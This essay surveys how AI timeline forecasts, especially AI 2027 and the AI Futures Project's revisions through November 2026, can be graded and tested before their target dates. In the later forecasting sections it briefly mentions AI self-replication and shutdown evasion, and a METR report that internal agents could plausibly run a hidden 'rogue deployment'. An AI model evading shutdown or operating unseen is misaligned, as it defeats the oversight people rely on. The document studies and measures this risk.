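*AI 2027* makes so many numerical predictions with dates that its authors could begin grading it within a year. They measured the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so a pace of 0.5 means something took twice as long as in the scenario. The table lists some of the predictions for 2025.

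| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72 percent and rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew slightly faster than in simulations that matched the scenario, but only about two-thirds as fast as on the mistaken graph. Coding agents became useful but unreliable, much as the scenario had described. AI's overall effect on the speed of software research fell furthest short of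 the prediction, mainly because the team had overestimated that effect at the start.

The overall pace depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computation, so the team averaged by category to avoid giving computation too much weight. A plain average of the individual results gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

By August 2026 the team put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips had apparently not come true, and a survey showed none of the expected rise in public attention to AI. The estimate of a six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models looked about right.

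The grade also implies a forecast. In the story, coding is automated about 1.75 years after publication, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, or mid-2027. This assumes that the gap between story and reality keeps growing steadily, which is doubtful for a story about acceleration.

### Five sets of dates

The forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. They do not all concern the same milestone.

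| Date of forecast | Median or expected date | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion in 2028; Lifland: superhuman coder in 2030 | Trends, tabletop exercises and the original model, adjusted by judgement |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: AC in 2030; Lifland: AC in mid-2032 | Corrected equations, limits on experiments and slower growth in inputs |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: AC in mid-2028; Lifland: AC in mid-2030 | New METR data and stronger coding models |
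| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: AC in November 2027; Lifland: AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift, revenue and the grading of *AI 2027* |
| November 2026 | All authors: SAR in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down | METR's study of research at Anthropic |

The April 2026 revision started from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, both slightly earlier than their December dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, a judgement based on how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement of the threshold.

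The measurements were also becoming less precise. Cotra gives Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is finding it increasingly difficult to tell strong models apart. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wanted other methods.

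### The report from inside Anthropic

Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main estimate, as summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

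Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is consistent with taking 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. A 1.7-fold speed-up would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although that contribution had been one of the scenario's worst predictions at the last grading.

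Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Every author now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. They supported the new dates with several calculations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
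| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The last method also keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the surprise came from a fault in the equations rather than from unusual settings, the remaining simulations could be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault but reached no firm conclusion.

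METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold, which would be much less surprising. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

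The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster internal progress. The direction seems right, but moving a forecast by a year or more because of one partly redacted report is hard to justify without giving considerable weight to the companies' own accounts.

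### The chance of a much later date

The medians hide large differences about slower outcomes. The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

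Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates were only about two years apart, but their 90th-percentile dates were forty years apart. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that the first milestone would not arrive by October 2070, and the milestones for research and general expertise might take longer still. His forecast therefore left a small but not negligible chance that the century would end without superintelligence.

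Much of the probability that the forecasters give to late dates comes from their judgement about what the model leaves out. In December 2025, the model's 90th-percentile date with Lifland's settings was 2062, which he moved to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. In August 2026, the model with Brendan Halstead's settings gave almost a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which he lowered to 80 percent because it felt too confident.

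Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the chance that governments or companies will deliberately slow it down, so late dates should be more likely than the forecasts indicate. Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could delay every milestone without contradicting the forecasts.

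## How a forecast to 2100 can be tested before 2100

Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not exist by October 2070. Judging his forecast only then would be too late to be useful. Some tests can start much earlier, though each covers only part of a forecast.

### Scoring an unfinished forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that an event has a 30 percent chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Saying 10 percent would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying zero would raise it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the same person would do best to exaggerate and say zero.

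Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It suits unfinished forecasts because "not yet" is also an outcome, and a full probability curve includes a probability for it.

Suppose three models put the chance of transformative AI arriving by the end of 2026 at 1, 10 and 30 percent. If it has not arrived by then, the models had given that outcome probabilities of 99, 90 and 70 percent. The table shows how much weight each model should have afterwards if all three started with equal weight.

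| Chance given to the event | Weight if it has not happened | Weight if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 24% |
| 30% | 27% | 73% |

A year without the event does little to distinguish the models that gave it a 1, 10 and 30 percent chance, although its occurrence would have nearly ruled out the 1 percent model. If each model gave the same probability every year, nine years without the event would favour the 1 percent model over the 30 percent model by more than 20 to 1. Reaching the same odds against the 10 percent model would take 32 years.

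A forecast can be tested sooner if its cumulative probability rises steeply. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave about 50 percent. If none exists by then, Lifland will have given that outcome nearly five times the probability Kokotajlo did. The International Futures and DICE-AI scenarios cannot be scored this way because they have no probabilities.

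### Checking the drivers

A forecast's drivers can be checked against evidence every year. If one forecaster expects effective compute to grow 2.5-fold a year and another expects tenfold, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 4 after one year and 64 after three. Even a rough measurement can then show which forecaster is closer, decades before their target dates. Crox and Epoch AI's data showed in this way that the growth rates in the biological anchors model were too slow.

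Checking each driver separately also prevents errors from cancelling out unnoticed, as Kurzweil's errors about computing prices and spending partly did.

But a model can be right about every driver and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose two models both predict that effective compute will grow tenfold a year, but one sets the threshold a million times higher. Their predicted dates will be six years apart. If growth later slows to 1.5-fold a year, the gap becomes 34 years.

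Data on drivers can refute a predicted threshold only after computation passes it without the expected result. Until then, the best available check is whether abilities short of the target appear at the levels of computation the model implies. Sarma and colleagues accordingly rate trends in computation as a highly robust signal, the continued link between computation and performance as medium, and specific dates as weak. These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

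Abilities are also hard to measure. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts. Leading models' scores then became so similar that the test could hardly rank them. Sarma and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed missing MMLU answer options correctly 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. A model can therefore reach a forecast score without having the ability the forecaster had in mind.

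### Hindcasting

Hindcasting means fitting a model to data up to some past year and comparing its predictions with what followed. The outcomes are already known, so a modeller can run the test today and repeat it with many cutoff years.

A forecast based on METR's time horizons can be tested within a year. In early 2025, the best model METR had tested had a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by eleven and a half months gives about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released at that point, had an estimated horizon of twelve hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the long-run trend was too slow. A doubling time of four months would have given about seven hours, which is inside the interval.

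A forecaster should not get credit for the four-month figure if they chose it after seeing the result. Hindcasts made with whole models have the same problem, because the modeller usually knows the history and may have designed the equations to fit it. In a stricter hindcast, the modeller fixes the equations and the fitting method first, then runs them from every possible starting year, as Roodman did with world output.

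Hindcasting can also separate wrong inputs from wrong equations. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 past climate projections with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did when the researchers replaced the emissions and other influences that modellers had assumed with those that occurred. Most of the misses therefore came from the inputs.

For AI, the equivalent would be to feed the actual growth in computation and algorithms into an old model and compare the abilities it predicts with those AI systems now have. Few models predict enough intermediate abilities for this. Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's takeoff model with observed ones and got an earlier date. That date is still in the future, so the exercise did not test the model's equations.

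Hindcasts cannot test how strongly automated research feeds back into further progress, because data from before 2020 contain almost no AI-driven research. Much of the disagreement about the 2030s and later comes from differing assumptions about that feedback.

### Which way should a forecast move?

A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction, so revisions provide evidence about calibration even if the predicted event never happens. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2040 might expect next year's news to either raise the figure to 50 percent or lower it to 30. If both are equally likely, the average is still 40. A forecaster who expected to be at 45 percent next year on average should say 45 percent now.

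This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. If AGI has a constant 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. That drift is predictable even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A median that keeps moving earlier is more surprising, because the passage of time alone would push it later.

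Even so, a long run of revisions toward earlier dates is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems. If revisions toward earlier and later dates were equally likely, the chance of six in a row toward earlier dates would be 1 in 64. But a calibrated forecaster might expect a 90 percent chance of news that raises the probability by one percentage point and a 10 percent chance of a setback that lowers it by nine. The average change would then be zero, but the chance of six increases in a row would be 53 percent.

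The size of the changes provides another check. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that, for a rational forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). If a forecast starts at 40 percent, the expected sum is 0.24 by the time the question is settled. Changes of ten points every month would reach that total in two years. Much more movement than expected, averaged over many questions, suggests overreaction to news, and much less suggests underreaction.

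Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates in the past five years, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. The forecasters all saw the same releases of ChatGPT and its successors. Sarma and colleagues consider the shared direction a robust signal, but they also warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same errors.

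If successive forecasts keep giving earlier dates, forecasters may be reacting too slowly, in which case they should move their dates even earlier now. The shift could also come from one large surprise that reached different groups at different times, or from a fashion that will reverse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need records of many forecasts on many questions, including questions that have resolved.

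### Choosing questions that would change minds

Short-term questions help test a forecast to 2100 only if their answers should affect beliefs about 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament, in which accuracy on early questions had almost no connection with estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore looked for better questions by organising an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposing sides conduct together.

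*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

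Sceptics and concerned participants could each summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and concerned participants 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

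The organisers measured each short-term question by how much its answer should improve a person's expected logarithmic score on the main question. In their example, Alice gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35 percent chance that AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28 percent, while its absence would lower it to 15.7. The value of the question to her is:

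0.35 × *D*(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × *D*(0.157, 0.20)

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

*D* measures how much better the new estimate *q* should score than the old estimate *p*, if *q* is right. The total is about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50 to Alice, so the question provides about 2 percent of that information. This was typical of the questions the concerned group found most useful.

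The table gives median answers for some of the questions. All have a deadline around 2030 except the one about growth.

| Question | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
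| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 12%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
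| World output exceeds its previous record by 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43%, 2% | 26%, 20% | 0.5%, 0.1% |

Answering the METR question should narrow the gap between the two sides more than answering any other, but only slightly. For a typical pair, with estimates of 22.9 and 0.2 percent, a yes would widen the gap from about 23 to 30 percentage points and a no would narrow it to 19. Weighting these outcomes by how likely the pair thought each was gives an expected reduction of about one point, or 5 percent of the gap. Most of that reduction comes from the concerned person lowering their estimate if the abilities fail to appear.

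Sceptics can be open to persuasion and still expect to learn little, because a low estimate limits the chance they can give to later holding a much higher one. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can give at most a 10 percent chance to ever receiving news that raises their estimate to 1 percent. Otherwise their expected future estimate would be higher than their present one, and they would fail the revision test.

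Several popular indicators had no value for the typical member of either group. These included American growth averaging 4 percent up to 2030 and a legal requirement to test AI before release. The rankings are rough because each group had only eleven people, each person spent about ten minutes on most questions, and the organisers did not ask how several surprising answers together would change anyone's mind.

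### The first answers

The mathematics question appears to have resolved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with the company's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified the steps with several checking programs the next day. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), which are on the question's list. The question also requires key pieces of the solution to have come from prompting an AI system, as judged by a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy.

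The sceptics gave this outcome a 20 percent chance and the concerned group gave it 10 percent, so it favours the sceptics' forecasts by 2 to 1. But it hardly affects the main question, because the typical sceptic had said it would make no difference and the concerned group would, if anything, have become slightly less worried. The proof also settles the later expert panel's question about whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

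The METR question is still open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the AI agents leading companies used internally could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing, and may have had a reason to try. This finding is closer to a yes than the sceptics' 1 percent suggests, but the question requires AI to have all three abilities, including evading shutdown outside a controlled environment.

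Most of the other questions will resolve around 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate side about 2100. The questions that would most change one group's views are almost entirely different from those that would most change the other's, so a side could score well overall mainly on questions that matter little to the dispute.

### Looking for acceleration in economic data

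Forecasts of explosive growth imply changes that should appear in economic statistics before the explosion. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (William Nordhaus, 2021) tests for these changes. It defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

One way to test a forecast of accelerating growth is to track what people spend their money on. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in computing and 1 percent elsewhere. If computing makes up a tenth of spending, average growth is 1.9 percent, and if it makes up half, the average is 5.5 percent. Growth therefore accelerates only if people spend a rising share of their income on the products that improve fastest. If those products get cheaper and people spend the savings on haircuts and housing, the slow sectors dominate the average, as in the Baumol effect.

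The other route to faster growth is through production. If computers and other capital can replace workers easily enough, businesses keep adding capital, its share of national income rises towards 100 percent, and growth accelerates. Signs of this would include a rising capital share, more information technology within the capital stock and faster productivity growth.

Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Spending had not shifted towards the fastest-improving products, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in capital were rising, but too slowly to suggest a singularity was near.

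The positive signs have since become stronger. American workers' share of business income fell to about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, and companies are spending far more on AI infrastructure. American productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000. Growth in world output has not accelerated. This evidence is consistent with both an ordinary investment boom and the first years of a larger economic change.

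Growth figures are slow to test a forecast when the predicted change is small. If world growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a simple calculation shows that a permanent rise of one point would take about nine years to stand out clearly. The extra 0.3 points in DICE-AI's ICT-like scenario would take about a century. A jump to 10 percent would be obvious within a year, but only after the growth explosion had started.

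Measurements of individual tasks arrive sooner, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with early-2025 AI tools, yet believed they were 20 percent faster. Economic data can also miss rapid progress inside a laboratory that has not yet deployed its systems. These tests suit forecasts of growth, such as GATE's, better than forecasts of when an ability will first exist.

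### The record over decades

Evidence from other fields could show whether anyone forecasts well over such long periods. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published one of the few careful tests, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had not improved the shorter-range forecasts.

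This shows that 25-year forecasts are not always hopeless and that expertise can help. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and AI has changed a great deal in the past five years, so the result may not apply to it.

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser learned little from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, because most were too vague to judge and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison either, so a high score could mean that the questions had been easy. Modern tournaments avoid most of these faults, but their long-range questions have not resolved yet.

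Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote their finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The comparison with non-experts is unreliable, because Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error remained in a widely cited study for years, and the RAND report repeated it in 2026.

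That episode supports another RAND finding, that the field has too little independent checking as well as too few resolved forecasts. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically reproduced their results, searched their code for mistakes or tried other assumptions. Such checks can begin as soon as a model is published. When titotal examined the model behind *AI 2027*, its developers ended up correcting several faults.

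### Forecasts that change the outcome

All these tests become harder to interpret when a forecast affects what it predicts. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and the semiconductor industry adopted this trend as a target and as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The trend continued partly because companies coordinated around it, so its success does not guarantee that a trend nobody plans around will last.

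AI forecasts can likewise affect the outcomes they predict. Forecasting an early date may attract money and researchers, which brings AI sooner, or alarm governments into slowing development. In the second case, a forecaster whose warning succeeded would get a bad score. Gordon and Helmer's consistent forecast, which stays correct after publication, solves this in principle, but making one requires knowing how the public will react.

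Conditional forecasts are more practical. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a reassessment, such as AI finishing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters would then find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

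A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. If governments paused AI development partly because of the AI Futures Project's early dates, those dates would go untested.
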